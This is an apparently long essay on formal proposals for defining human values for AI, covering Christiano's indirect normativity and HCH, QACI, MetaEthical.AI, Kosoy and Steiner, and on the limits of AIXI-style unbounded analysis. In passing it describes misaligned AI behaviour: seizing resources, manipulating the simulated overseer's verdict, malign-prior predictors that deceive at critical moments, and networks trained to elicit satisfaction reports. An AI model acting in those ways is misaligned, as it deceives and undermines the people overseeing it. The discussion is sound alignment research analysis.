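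A commenter on *Formalizing Value Extrapolation* doubts that the AI could see this. Suppose we replace the scans in the definition with a cryptographic hash of them, a code that is easy to calculate from the scans but practically impossible to reverse. With unlimited computing, the definition still picks out the same Ruth, because an exhaustive search would recover the scans. An AI on real hardware could deduce nothing about her from this definition. Christiano replies that the AI could use the models people already have of one another, or ask people. The commenter answers that people can't explain formally what "torture" means, so the AI would first need a usable model of a human being. A precise definition can therefore still give no guidance to a machine that has to act now.

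That gap could be dangerous because, until the AI has some idea of the verdict, it has no understanding of human values to restrain it and might seize resources to calculate the verdict sooner. Another commenter thinks an AI clever enough to see the advantage of taking over would probably also see that it should do so harmlessly. This is plausible only if the AI can reason about Ruth's verdict early on, which is the point in dispute.

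Christiano's normative assumption is that Ruth's final verdict overrides anything she said or did on the way to it. This adds no new evidence, because the complete table of her behaviour already contains the verdict as one of its entries. The definition also assumes that Ruth is not anti-rational, since an anti-rational Ruth would deliberate for centuries and then enter the number she least wanted to enter.

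### When the deliberation goes wrong

A person who spends centuries in a simulation may not stay sane or remain the same person. One commenter imagines someone kidnapped, shut in a box and told to spend the rest of their life on a single moral question. That person might become resentful or mentally ill, and give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replies that someone with unlimited computing power would probably begin by making a very pleasant place to work and creating a community of copies of herself or simulations of other people.

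He accepts that her values might still change. For example, she would soon realise that she was hypothetical, which might alter her view of how much hypothetical people matter. Commenters add further worries:

- Small early choices about her surroundings could have large effects on everything she decides later.
- She might create an attractive companion to keep her company and put off the work indefinitely.
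- One person may be unable to organise a whole community while also preventing her own values from drifting.
- If human values are partly selfish, the simulated people might tell the AI to benefit them instead of the living.

Some of these problems have practical remedies. Ruth could work for short periods, compare notes with copies of herself who had made different early choices, and discard verdicts on which they disagreed. But she would also need to tell corruption from learning. Suppose she stops eating meat after 200 years. Most people would call this learning if a good argument had persuaded her, but they might not if loneliness had made her sentimental about her simulated cows. Someone has to decide what counts as corruption before the simulation starts or trust Ruth to decide from inside it, and either choice is a further normative assumption.

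The AI could also influence her without sending her a message. To grade the AI, she has to predict its behaviour, so her verdict may depend on how it would respond to each one she could give. It might behave in a way that makes her favour a verdict it can easily satisfy. To prevent this, one commenter suggests giving the simulation no input and having its inhabitants avoid simulating the AI until they know how to do so safely. But they must eventually consider the AI, because that is how they control it.

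Christiano himself says that nobody would want to run an AI with these values. He thinks the definition is useful because it is precise enough for people to state concrete objections. The discussion supports this, since most of the objections are to a particular step that someone could try to repair.

### Ruth consulting Ruth

Christiano's later definition avoids the centuries alone. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), he imagines a person with a question-answering machine that perfectly imitates how she would answer if she had the machine. The name stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", so it contains itself, as the definition does:

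$$\text{HCH}(q) = \text{Ruth's answer to } q \text{ when she can put questions to HCH}$$

Suppose Ruth is asked whether she should move to another city. She splits the question into smaller ones, such as what she would earn there and how often she would see her mother. A copy of Ruth receives each of these, answers it if it is easy, and otherwise splits it again. The answers return to the Ruth at the top, who combines them. The normative assumption is that Ruth's ordinary judgment, with enough help of this kind, is the right standard. Christiano calls HCH the best way he knows to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely. In another version of the post, *Humans consulting HCH*, he calls it "a pretty problematic model" with few rivals.

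The equation may have more than one solution. If Ruth always passes a question on unchanged, it reduces to $\text{HCH}(q) = \text{HCH}(q)$, which any answer satisfies. A commenter, cousin_it, describes a worse solution, in which HCH returns a message that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same message. Christiano agrees that HCH is not uniquely defined unless every chain of questions ends, and says that someone would have to rule out bad solutions. Fixing the number of levels makes the answer unique, because the people at the bottom answer unaided and each level's answers determine those of the level above. Even then, a copy of Ruth could send a misleading answer upwards.

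It is also unclear how much such an arrangement could achieve. cousin_it asks about a tree with ten levels, in which each person thinks for one day and asks ten questions, which adds up to about 1.1 billion people and three million years of work. Christiano guesses that they could get from knowing no calculus to general relativity, at least if they could also pass along references to information without copying it out. He adds that most people are less optimistic. cousin_it objects that one day is not long enough to become fluent in calculus. If understanding general relativity requires one mind to hold a great deal at once, adding more people may not help.

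Mistakes are another difficulty. Suppose each person makes an error one day in a hundred, nobody checks anything, and a single error anywhere ruins the final answer. A tree with three levels contains 111 people and gives the right answer 33 per cent of the time, while one with four levels contains 1,111 people and gives it about once in 70,000 attempts. The people in HCH would have to use many of their questions to check one another's work, which helps only if a correct answer is easier to recognise than to find.

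Even a tree that made no errors would behave like Ruth rather than like a neutral instrument. If she would deceive somebody for what she considered a good cause, HCH would too. Christiano hopes that a prudent person could make the arrangement both capable and faithful to her interests, but he sees a tension between these goals because more caution probably means less capability. His practical variants replace the perfect imitation with a prediction algorithm or a reinforcement learner. Amplification and debate are later attempts to build something similar.

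### A question that nobody sent

In HCH and the 2012 proposal, someone still has to tell the machine which physical object is Ruth. Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, points to her through a computer file. Before the AI has any goal, a program generates a large random file, the "question", and sends it to Ruth's computer. She thinks about it for a day and sends back a file with her answer. The AI then starts to pursue a goal, which depends on what she would have answered if the question had been different.

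The first imagined question might be how to score the AI's actions well. The next could include her answer, for her to improve. A chain of 36,500 such questions would give a century of her work, though she would never age more than a day and would know about the earlier days only from the previous day's file. The AI cannot manipulate her into giving a convenient answer, because the original day is over before the AI begins.

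Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, try to write all this as mathematics. Their learner considers every computable universe and has to find the file in it. It uses pairs of programs, $f$ and $g$. The program $f$ takes a complete state of the world, $\omega$, and separates it into the file $b$ and everything else, $\tau$. The program $g$ puts a different file $b'$ together with $\tau$ to make a new state, $\omega' = g(b', \tau)$. For a single replacement file, the weight of a pair is roughly

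$$w(f,g) \;\propto\; S(f,g) \times \frac{\text{how much past } \omega \text{ and } \omega' \text{ share}}{\text{running time of } f \text{ and } g}$$

where $S(f,g)$ is higher for simpler programs. A pair that reads and rewrites the memory of Ruth's laptop should do well. A pair that changes the file by inventing a world with a different history should do badly, because the two worlds share little of their past.

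The learner then runs the altered world forward and looks for an answer file. The answer must carry a signature, a code of $2^{31}$ bits (about 270 megabytes) calculated from the question and the answer, so other data are very unlikely to match it by accident. The learner interprets the answer as a mathematical function that scores each possible action between 0 and 1. It combines the scores from all the plausible locations of the file, and the AI looks for the action with the highest combined score. Leake and Persson have not settled how to combine the scores, but they consider averaging them or using a bargaining rule that reduces the scope for threats between the scoring functions.

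An earlier post, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, concedes that in most other worlds the extraction would return "garbage". The hope is that the right answers will outweigh the garbage. Suppose 1 per cent of the weight falls on programs that work and agree on one answer, and the other 99 per cent is spread evenly over a billion wrong ones. The right answer then has ten million times the weight of any single wrong one. This works only if the wrong answers are scattered, and someone could make them agree by planting copies of the question file elsewhere in the universe. Leake and Persson try to prevent this by preferring the copy closest in time and by giving the AI further data about where it is.

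Leake's normative assumption is that whatever the person is trying to achieve during the interval is the right goal. In a discussion of *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change* (Orthogonal developed QACI), one contributor writes that if the person wanted to fill the world with diamonds, the AI would do that. He sees no problem with giving the person this power, because that was the intention. The choice of person and day therefore matters a great deal. If the real Ruth had a fever that day, for example, every imagined Ruth in the chain would have one too.

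### Values in the brain's own program

June Ku's project, MetaEthical.AI, instead defines values through a model of the brain. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* starts from mathematical models of the world and of every adult human brain in it. These are causal Markov models, networks in which each variable depends directly only on its immediate causes. For each brain, an idealised learner would find the decision algorithm that the brain implements and work out its "rational utility function". The learner would then combine everyone's utility functions into one goal for the AI.

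Ku defines the rational utility function as the one that the brain's own decision algorithm would arrive at if it made better decisions "while avoiding unrelated distortions of value". By decisions she means higher-order ones, about what to value or how to decide. Suppose Ruth values an extra nine minutes in bed but regrets them every day, and also holds that she should not value anything she regrets every day. If she applied her own standard better, she would give the nine minutes less weight. The normative assumption is that such standards have authority over ordinary wants, and that a brain's algorithm reveals which are standards and which are ordinary wants.

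The learner must also work out what Ruth's thoughts are about. In *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, Ku starts with sense data, each of which refers to its own occurrence, and builds other meanings by combining them logically and causally. Ruth's concept of a bus might refer to whatever typically causes a certain rumble and large red shape. The AI can then pursue actual buses, not just her impressions of them.

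A learner can infer more from the algorithm than from behaviour, since two different programs can produce the same policy, but some ambiguity remains. Suppose one circuit calculates a number for each drink and picks the highest, while another calculates the same numbers with the signs reversed and picks the lowest. A scan would distinguish them, but an observer would still have to decide whether each number represented a reward or a penalty. A sensible convention settles that question. It is harder to say which of the brain's many signals represent values at all. Unlike Ku, Kaj Sotala, in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, identifies values with mental representations that encode the brain's value function, in roughly the sense used in reinforcement learning. A craving might count as a value on his definition and as a distortion on hers.

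Combining different people's utility functions also requires choosing a rule for weighing them. Suppose one plan is worth 10 to Ruth and 1 to her neighbour, and another is worth 4 to each. Adding up the values favours the first plan, while prioritising the worse-off person favours the second. Even the addition depends on a scale for comparing the two people, because doubling all of Ruth's numbers would describe her preferences equally well.

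Critics also question Ku's assumption about higher-order standards. One asks how anyone could measure how distorted a value is, or tell whether a distortion is "unrelated". Another, commenting on *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, prefers Christiano's 2012 proposal because it takes fewer positions in metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true. The same critic suspects that people's fundamental norms leave most of their moral views open, and that competition for status settles many of them. Some people may want to freeze their present views against further reflection. Ku's method would reveal such a wish, but overruling it would require some further reason. Ku says she is aiming for a definition that is as philosophically correct as possible, so a mistake in the philosophy would be serious even if nobody ever ran the program.

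### Finding an agent in a physical world

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, asks which utility function makes it most reasonable to call a given program an intelligent agent. The AI then adopts that function. This approach doesn't require a simulated study for Ruth or a language for writing down her conclusions.

If a person is rational, seeing her make more varied choices narrows the range of values she could hold. Suppose tea is worth 1 to Ruth and water is worth 0. If we see only that she picks tea over coffee and coffee over water, coffee could be worth anything between 0 and 1. If she also prefers coffee to an even chance of tea or water, but prefers a 70 per cent chance of tea (and otherwise water) to coffee, then coffee must be worth between 0.5 and 0.7. A learner that guesses 0.6, the middle of the range, will be off by at most 0.1.

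Kosoy allows for irrationality by modelling a person as having limited computing power and possibly strange initial beliefs about logical questions. Her example is a patient who starts out 90 per cent sure that homeopathy works better than conventional medicine. A controlled trial favours conventional medicine, but when hurried, the patient misses the implication and takes the homeopathic pill. With time to think, the patient may realise that the trial reveals which treatment works and take the conventional pill. The utility function that best explains both choices rewards taking whichever medicine works. The learner would therefore prefer the conventional pill for this patient, even if the patient usually took the homeopathic one.

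Kosoy's normative assumption is that a person's choices after more thought reveal what they were aiming at in their hurried choices. She acknowledges that inferring the utility function and the strange beliefs together might overfit, and says she has no complete answer. Strange beliefs could make a wrong utility function fit the person's behaviour, as the anti-rational planner does. For example, the inference could conclude that Ruth loves coffee and has an unshakeable belief that ordering tea is the way to get it. Kosoy expects the right formalism to give more weight to natural explanations, but nobody has shown that it would.

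Christiano objected to Kosoy's approach using the example of a committee. If the members are rational and no change to their joint policy could benefit one without harming another, Kosoy can show that the committee acts as if it were maximising a weighted sum of their utilities. Real committees have rarely reached such a compromise. Christiano could not see how to infer the compromise from a committee's decisions except by working out how the committee would reflect and then running that reflection, which leads back to his own proposal.

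They also disagreed about feasibility. Kosoy thinks a real AI could hardly reason about Christiano's simulation, because it would take so much computation and has so little structure that a learner could exploit. Her learner could practise on artificial agents whose utility functions are known and then move on to people. Christiano replied that this relies on strong assumptions about how well the training would transfer to humans. Both criticisms seem fair, and answering one does not answer the other.

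Before inferring anyone's utility function, the AI must identify the right agent. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the designer marks certain events in the model as the human's actions. *New year, new research agenda post* warns that the robot will learn the values of whatever fills "the agent-shaped hole". For example, if the designer applies the label "Ruth" to everything that touches the alarm clock, including her cat, the robot will partly learn the cat's values. In Kosoy's later proposal, PreDCA, the AI works out mathematically which agent came before it and what that agent's utility function is. Leake designed QACI as an alternative because she found it hard to predict whether this mathematics would pick out the part of the user's mind whose values we want.

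### A smoker and his own interpretation

Charlie Steiner's 2022 sketch, *New year, new research agenda post*, leaves more of the interpretation open to revision. He imagines a learner with infinite computing power that generates a huge variety of predictive models, from simple to all-encompassing, each with some claims about what a person values. The learner scores each model using rules and human labels. It combines the high-scoring models to rate plans, and searches those models for meta-preferences, which are preferences about how others should interpret the person. It then adjusts the rules to respect these meta-preferences a little better and repeats the process.

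Steiner's example is a smoker whose behaviour is easy to predict by assuming that he wants cigarettes, but who wants anyone modelling him to treat this as an addiction and not as a true preference. Suppose the smoker is called Sam and only two models of him remain, one that treats smoking as a true preference and one that treats it as an addiction. The numbers below are invented. Each model loses a point for every bit in its description and for every bit of Sam's behaviour that it leaves unexplained, and each extra point doubles a model's weight. Someone has also labelled as good a scene in which Sam climbs a hill without coughing. The addiction model gains a point for this, because only that model implies that Sam values such moments.

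| | Craving is a value | Craving is an addiction |
|---|---:|---:|
| Length of the model, in bits | 100 | 108 |
| Unexplained behaviour, in bits | 50 | 46 |
| Points for the label | 0 | 1 |
| Starting score | −150 | −153 |
| Share of the weight | 8/9 | 1/9 |
| Score after one revision | −152 | −153 |
| Share of the weight after one revision | 2/3 | 1/3 |

At the start, the model that treats the craving as a value has a three-point lead. If it rates buying Sam cigarettes at +1 and the other model rates it at −1, the average is about 0.78, so an assistant would buy them. But under both models, Sam's conversation implies that he wants others to treat the craving as an addiction. The learner therefore adds a rule that takes two points from any model that treats the craving as a value. The lead shrinks to one point and the average rating falls to 0.33. The assistant would still buy the cigarettes,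 but if the next round takes off another two points, the average becomes −0.33 and the assistant would no longer buy them.

The models make the same predictions as before, including that Sam will keep smoking. The revision changes only which of his actions count as evidence of what he values. Steiner thinks that avoiding manipulation requires the same step. When people call an advertisement manipulative, they are asking others not to treat the resulting behaviour as a sign of what they really want. A learner that ignored such requests would conclude that people like being deceived.

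Sam's request is also behaviour that needs interpreting. A third model might be that he enjoys smoking and talks about addiction to please his doctor. If the starting rules favoured this model, the learner would find no meta-preference and the revision would change nothing. The result therefore still depends on the choice of starting rules. Steiner accepts this. He thinks people have no essence of value for a learner to discover, so someone must choose how to model them. His open questions include which judgments about bias to build in at the start, how to get models that describe the world on a human scale, and how to handle an AI whose actions can affect its own hardware.

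### Where the revision ends

Having to choose the starting rules would matter less if every reasonable choice led to the same result. A small change to Sam's case shows why it may not. Suppose that the model on which he values smoking also includes a meta-preference, namely that others should ignore his guilt because it comes from social pressure. Each model now asks for a revision in its own favour. Let $d$ be the lead of the smoking model in points, and let the learner change it in proportion to the difference between the two models' shares of the weight:

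$$d_{\text{next}} = d + 2\,(w_{\text{value}} - w_{\text{addiction}})$$

If $d$ starts at 3, the shares are 8/9 and 1/9 and $d$ grows to about 4.6. If $d$ starts at −1, it falls to about −1.7. Further rounds push the two cases apart, until one learner is practically certain that Sam values smoking and the other is practically certain that he does not. Sam is the same in both cases, so the different outcomes come from a four-point difference in the starting rules. The revisions might also never settle. If Sam resented being treated as an addict and asked for the opposite interpretation whenever the learner treated him as one, the rules could swing back and forth forever.

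The other proposals can have the same problem. HCH may have several solutions, and simulated deliberators who make different early choices may reach different verdicts. Eliezer Yudkowsky's earlier idea of coherent extrapolated volition, which Steiner quotes, restricts the goal to wishes for which "the extrapolation converges rather than diverges". A machine based on Steiner's sketch could similarly be cautious about plans on which the models disagree. A designer could run the process from many starting points and let the machine act only where the results agree.

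This would probably protect people from the worst results of a bad starting rule, but all the starting points could still share a mistake. Caution can also do harm. If an assistant does nothing about Sam's cigarettes because its models disagree, it has in effect left him to go on smoking. Nobody can run the deliberations, so we can't yet say how much agreement there would be. Steiner's general advice is to ask for less when a demand is impossible. A unique and complete account of what Sam wants may be impossible, but a learner might still establish that he would rather nobody encouraged him to smoke.

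## When does an unbounded solution teach nothing about real systems?

Charlie Steiner's learner, which revises its own rules for interpreting a smoker, would need a computer that nobody can build. In *New year, new research agenda post*, he calls learning values with infinite computing power "a nice party trick" and says it isn't what researchers are ultimately after. He expects the alignment tax, the extra cost or delay of building a system safely, to be tiny once people know how to model humans well, but admits the tax is infinite in his own "laboratory". He also suspects that his account of how results carry over from that setting to machine learning isn't good enough.

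An unbounded solution may teach nothing about real systems if it can't be adapted to run with limited computing power. Shannon's perfect chess player can be adapted, because a shallower search of the same tree still plays chess. A scheme for learning Ruth's values may have no version that works with less computing power. It may also leave out the difficult part of the problem, or contain a mistake that nobody has found.

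### Leaving out the hard part

Eliezer Yudkowsky defends unbounded analysis, but he also gives an example of how it goes wrong. Suppose an AI can design its own successor, and researchers want to know how it could make sure the successor keeps the AI's goals. With unlimited computing power, the AI can simply simulate the successor exactly, look at everything it would ever do, and approve it if the results are good.

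No real designer can exactly simulate what a more capable system will do. The programmers of Deep Blue could not predict its moves, or they could have beaten Kasparov themselves. They trusted it because they knew what kind of move it was searching for. An AI that builds something more capable than itself also has to reason in general terms. Researchers wanted to understand this reasoning, but a solution that relies on exact simulation does not need it.

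Exact simulation also requires the first AI to be larger than its successor. If each machine can be at most 90 per cent as large as the one that checks it, the tenth successor will be at most 35 per cent as large as the original. Yudkowsky therefore adds a requirement that the AI be able to approve successors it can't simulate. Researchers then tried giving the AI an unlimited search for mathematical proofs about its successor. Such a search is as impractical as exact simulation, but they could not get it to work fully even in theory, which suggests that some of the original difficulty remained.

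An undefined term can hide the hard part instead. AIXI cannot represent the possibility of dropping an anvil on its own head, because its formula treats it as separate from the world. A designer could add a term for the expected value of every effect on the agent's own hardware. The formula would look complete, but nobody could program it because the new term comes with no method of calculation. A value learner with a function called "what Ruth would want on reflection" may have the same defect. Yudkowsky regards a paper that was very easy to write as a warning sign.

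Steiner sensibly guards against this in *New year, new research agenda post* by listing the "miracles" in his own sketch, which are the steps that nobody yet knows how to carry out, such as translating a person's values into the AI's description of the world. He suggests trying to solve each step, break it into smaller ones, or show that it is impossible and ask for something else.

### Programs that nobody runs

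A programmer who makes a mistake in a sorting program will probably notice when the output is in the wrong order. Nobody can run an unbounded solution, so mistakes in it can go unnoticed for longer. For example, in 2002 Marcus Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every computable environment and better in at least one. Thirteen years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every policy is Pareto optimal, even one that does nothing, so the 2002 result gives no reason to prefer AIXI.

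The proof compares the policy of never waking Ruth with any rival that might beat it, in a situation where the two act differently. Some computable environment leads to that situation, then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that lets her sleep and 0 forever to an agent that does anything else. The rival does worse in this environment, so it does not do at least as well in every environment.

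Hutter's theorem was correct, but it gave no reason to prefer AIXI to an assistant that never acts. Theorists discovered this through further mathematics rather than an experiment, so they can find some of these problems themselves. A working prototype might have revealed it sooner, because a designer who saw an idle assistant pass a quality test would immediately realize that the test was useless.

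Steiner worries that researchers will solve the philosophical problems in value learning "wrongly but confidently". He says that schemes which model human values explicitly are less robust to sign errors, because it takes fewer accidental reversals to turn a good outcome into an awful one. Ruth's behaviour might not reveal such an error, since an anti-rational planner, which minimises reward, fits it just as well once the rewards are reversed. Steiner is less sure that these schemes are also more vulnerable to earlier, more complicated mistakes than schemes that rely on large numbers of human labels.

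### Approximating AIXI

Even a correct solution may not help anyone build something. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an exposition of AIXI, makes this point with the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of towns. If AIXI knew the distances, it would find the route by a complete internal search. Using AIXI replaces a hard calculation with an uncomputable one, and doesn't help solve the problem until somebody supplies an efficient approximation.

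The same work describes a computable version called AIXI*tl*. Before each action, it runs every program of up to $l$ bits for up to $t$ steps. Each program proposes an action and estimates the reward that will follow. A bad program could be chosen because its estimate is too high, so AIXI*tl* admits only programs with a proof, of limited length, that they never overestimate. It then takes the action with the highest estimate.

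There are about $2^l$ programs to run, so the time for each action is of the order of

$$2^l \times t$$

AIXI*tl* is slower than the programs it chooses from by only a constant factor, but that constant is about 10^30 when $l$ is 100, which is about enough for a dozen letters of text. At a microsecond per program, one action would take 4 × 10^16 years, roughly three million times the age of the universe. The search for proofs takes further time.

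A simpler version mixes together all environments that short, fast programs can describe, and searches ahead by brute force. In chess, it would eventually do better than any brute-force player with a time limit of $t$, but *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* calls it "practically useless", even ignoring the factor of $2^l$, because a brute-force player with a reasonable time limit plays very badly. A bounded version can also have faults of its own. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) constructs a "Gödel prior", a set of starting weights that prevents AIXI*tl* from taking any action at all.

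Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, built a version of AIXI that runs on an ordinary workstation. They replaced its mixture of all programs with a mixture of much simpler predictors, which look for patterns in at most the last 96 bits of experience. Instead of searching all possible futures, their version samples futures at random, looking no more than 12 steps ahead.

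One of the test problems has a tiger behind one door and gold behind another. The agent gains 10 for opening the door with the gold, loses 100 for opening the door with the tiger, and loses 1 each time it listens. Listening gives the tiger's correct location 85 per cent of the time. If the agent hears the tiger once on the left, opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of $0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 = -6.5$, so it should listen again. If the second sound agrees with the first, the probability that the tiger is on the left rises to 97 per cent, and the expected reward for opening the right-hand door rises to about 6.7. Listening until one side has two more sounds than the other earns about 1.1 a step on average. The agent, which had to learn how the problem worked from experience, earned 1.12.

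It came close to the best possible performance on eight small problems. The table shows what it needed for four of them.

| Problem | Steps of experience | Sampled futures per action | Time per action |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Finding cheese in a small maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 s |
| Tiger and gold | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
| Noughts and crosses against a random opponent | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 s |
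| Poker with three cards | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 s |

The agent played a version of Pacman in which it saw only its immediate surroundings. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run away from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, when they are harmless.

These results show that AIXI can guide the design of a working program, and the agent matched or beat two other algorithms on the small problems. However, Veness and colleagues say it would be unrealistic to expect it to handle real images or sound. The agent also lacks one of AIXI's most attractive features, which is that AIXI explores exactly as much as is worthwhile, as in the example of the assistant that tried the radio. Exploring this way requires planning further ahead than the practical agent could, so its designers made it choose random actions some of the time. The approximation also leaves out what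 a value learner most needs, because patterns in the last 96 bits could hardly represent a person with values.

The situation had not changed much by 2026. Genewein and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, write that practical algorithms that scale remain "elusive". They compare AIXI to thermodynamics, which does not immediately show an engineer how to build a modern combustion engine. Versions of AIXI with a "speed prior", which favours programs that run quickly, are computable but still impractical. Brute-force versions need rapidly growing amounts of computing for each further improvement.

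Genewein and colleagues are more hopeful about an indirect connection. Newer theoretical work suggests that a sufficiently good predictor could do most of what AIXI does, and training a large model to predict text can be seen as a limited form of the universal prediction that AIXI relies on. They think this lends some support to the idea that present methods could achieve a great deal, but they consider the arguments incomplete and say that this theory is arguably not the main reason modern AI developed. So AIXI may help explain systems that engineers built for other reasons, which is less useful than what Shannon provided for a designer deciding what to build next.

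### Which faults belong to AIXI alone?

An ideal learner's faults can mislead researchers as much as its successes, because a real system may not share a fault that comes from one particular idealised design. AIXI, for example, is separate from its environment, but later theorists designed ideal agents that are not. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* predict their own actions as well as their observations. Two identical copies of such an agent can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Each copy treats its own choice as evidence of what the other will do. AIXI cannot reason this way because its own policy is not part of the world it predicts.

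AIXI's dependence on its starting weights is a more general problem. For prediction, the choice of programming language matters less as data accumulate. Leike and Hutter show that no such result holds for AIXI's actions. For any computable policy, they construct a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI follow it. Suppose the policy is to wake Ruth with the chime every morning. The prior puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves normally as long as the assistant uses the chime, but gives no further reward once the assistant tries anything else.

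If this environment has ten times the weight of all the ordinary ones together, and rewards are between 0 and 1, the expected reward for trying the radio is at most

$$\frac{10}{11} \times 0 + \frac{1}{11} \times 1 \approx 0.09$$

An assistant that expects 0.5 from the chime will never try the radio. More mornings won't change this, because both kinds of environment produce the same observations until it disobeys. It can predict perfectly what will happen after the chime and never find out that the radio would have been better. A suitable choice of prior can even give the policy of doing nothing an almost perfect score on the measure of intelligence that AIXI is supposed to maximise. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" that depends on the choice of computer.

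Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the dogmatic computer in the example is unnatural, and one could object that nobody would choose it. But it is difficult to say what a natural computer would be. We might require it to run ordinary programs without making them much longer, but the dogmatic computer passes this test, since ordinary programs need at most four extra bits on it.

The problem affects many Bayesian agents besides AIXI. Leike and Hutter say that any Bayesian mixture over environments that react to the agent is vulnerable if the weights can be arbitrary. But the Bayesian agent ends up acting almost optimally in a class of environments where it can always recover from its actions and has a long enough future to benefit from what it learns. The problem therefore depends on the possibility of irreversible mistakes, which real systems can also make.

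Forcing the agent to explore more removes the prior's influence in the long run, but it creates a new danger. Leike and Hutter describe an agent that eventually does well on average in every computable environment, but only by trying actions it already knows are very likely to be harmful or dangerous. Such an assistant might disconnect the smoke alarm to learn what happens. It could also meet the formal standard by entering a trap it cannot leave, because every action there may be equally good.

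### Is the universal prior malign?

John Maxwell gave the malign universal prior as an example of a failure that appears only in the limit. Paul Christiano set out the argument for it in 2016. If a program simulates a universe with intelligent inhabitants, they might work out that beings elsewhere use Solomonoff induction to make important decisions. If they could control the part of their universe that the program prints, they could make it print correct predictions for a long time and then a false one when it mattered most.

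This would work only if their program had enough weight. Suppose an honest program needs 400 bits for the laws of physics and 200 bits to say which of the universe's many data streams comes from Ruth's alarm clock, for a total of 600. The other program might need 450 bits. If its inhabitants divide their attention between $2^{100}$ possible targets, that adds 100 bits, so the program's effective length for Ruth's assistant is 550 bits. It would then have $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, times the weight of the honest program. With $2^{200}$ targets, its effective length would be 650 bits, and the honest program would have the same advantage over it.

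These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, so the argument shows that manipulation is possible in principle but not that it would happen. Sceptics can also point out that inhabitants of different universes may want different things and would struggle to work out who is using the predictor and why.

Running time matters more for real systems. Solomonoff induction does not penalise it, so a program loses no weight for simulating a universe for billions of years. Suppose instead that a predictor divides each program's weight by its running time, and the simulation takes 10^40 times as long as the honest program. The simulation then loses about 133 bits relative to the honest program, which turns its 50-bit lead into an 83-bit deficit. A predictor that considers only simple hypotheses, such as patterns in the last 96 bits, is safer still, because those hypotheses contain no simulated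 inhabitants.

In this form, the fault therefore seems mostly limited to predictors that consider every program and ignore running time. But a weaker form, which does not require simulating a universe, could affect real systems. A training process that searches a very wide range of programs for a good predictor might find one that pursues its own goals and predicts well because doing so serves them.

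### What returns with finite resources

*What is ambitious value learning?* names several practical problems that disappear with unlimited computing power and data. One is acting on a utility function before the estimate has settled. Suppose an assistant compares 1,000 plans that are all worth 0 to Ruth, and its estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The plan with the highest estimate will appear to be worth about 3.2, whereas if there were only one plan, its estimate would be right on average. A more powerful search finds more plans that the assistant has overvalued, so a learner that is accurate enough for a weak planner may be dangerous for a strong one.

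Real learners also face distributional shift, which means that circumstances change. An assistant that has watched Ruth only on working days may have learned that she always prefers an early alarm, which will be wrong when she retires. Unlimited data would have included her retirement, but a real learner has to extrapolate from what it has seen.

Training can also stop at a poor solution. An idealised learner compares all possible explanations of Ruth's behaviour, but a real one usually starts with a guess and improves it in small steps. It may settle on the theory that she loves sleep because every small change to that theory makes it fit the data worse, even though a quite different theory about her short-sightedness would fit better. The same can happen when a system searches for a plan that satisfies the utility function it has learned.

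The idealisation can also hide a difference between the objective designers use in training and the goals the trained system acquires. AIXI's objective is part of the formula that chooses its actions, whereas in ordinary machine learning the objective only determines which changes to a neural network are kept during training. Suppose the designers reward an assistant for every morning on which Ruth says she is satisfied. One network might try to satisfy her, and another might try to get her to say she is satisfied. If both earn the same reward in training, that reward does not favour the first network over the second.

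If these two networks behave identically on all the training data, more computing power would not distinguish them. More varied data might distinguish them, for instance data from mornings when Ruth's answer was easy to influence and the designers knew what she really thought. A proof that a utility function is good does not address this problem, because the proof assumes that the system maximises the function it receives.

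### Judging programs by what they can run

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a different ideal in 1995. They thought that a theory of intelligence should compare programs that a given machine can actually run. In their definition, a program is bounded optimal if it does at least as well as any other program on the same machine:

$$p^* = \arg\max_{p \in P_M} V(p, M, E, U)$$

Here $P_M$ is the set of programs that machine $M$ can run, $E$ is the set of environments it may face, and $U$ is the utility function. $V$ is the value the program achieves, including any losses from running too slowly. Suppose Ruth's assistant has ten seconds to decide whether to wake her. A method that is always right but takes a minute is useless, and a rough rule that takes one second and is right 80 per cent of the time may be the best available.

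The best program for a machine may be very hard to find, so Russell and Subramanian also accept programs that could match it if run on a machine faster by a constant factor, at least on sufficiently difficult problems. In some cases the factor is small. Suppose the assistant doesn't know how long it has, and longer methods give better answers. It can run methods that take 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds in turn and use the last completed answer. If the deadline comes just before the 8-second method finishes, nearly 15 seconds have passed and it must use the 4-second answer. On a computer four times as fast, it would always do at least as well as a program that had known the deadline in advance. AIXI*tl* also loses only a constant factor, but its constant is $2^l$ instead of 4. A guarantee that allows any constant is of little use until someone calculates the constant.

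This is a good objection to treating AIXI as the standard for real machines. But bounded optimality is defined in terms of $U$, so for learning values, somebody still has to supply $U$. Even the best program for a household computer will serve Ruth badly if $U$ comes from a mistaken theory of her snoozing. Unbounded analysis is more useful for working out what $U$ should be, and bounded optimality for working out how to pursue it. A designer who has a good definition of Ruth's values still needs to know which mistakes a program with limited computing power will make.

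### The dispute over MIRI's record

Critics have also asked whether unbounded analysis has produced enough to justify the effort. MIRI was the main institute doing this work. After reviewing its research, the foundation Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 but expressed strong reservations. The foundation's technical advisers were not impressed by the papers they reviewed, and some doubted that the work was relevant to reducing risks from AI.

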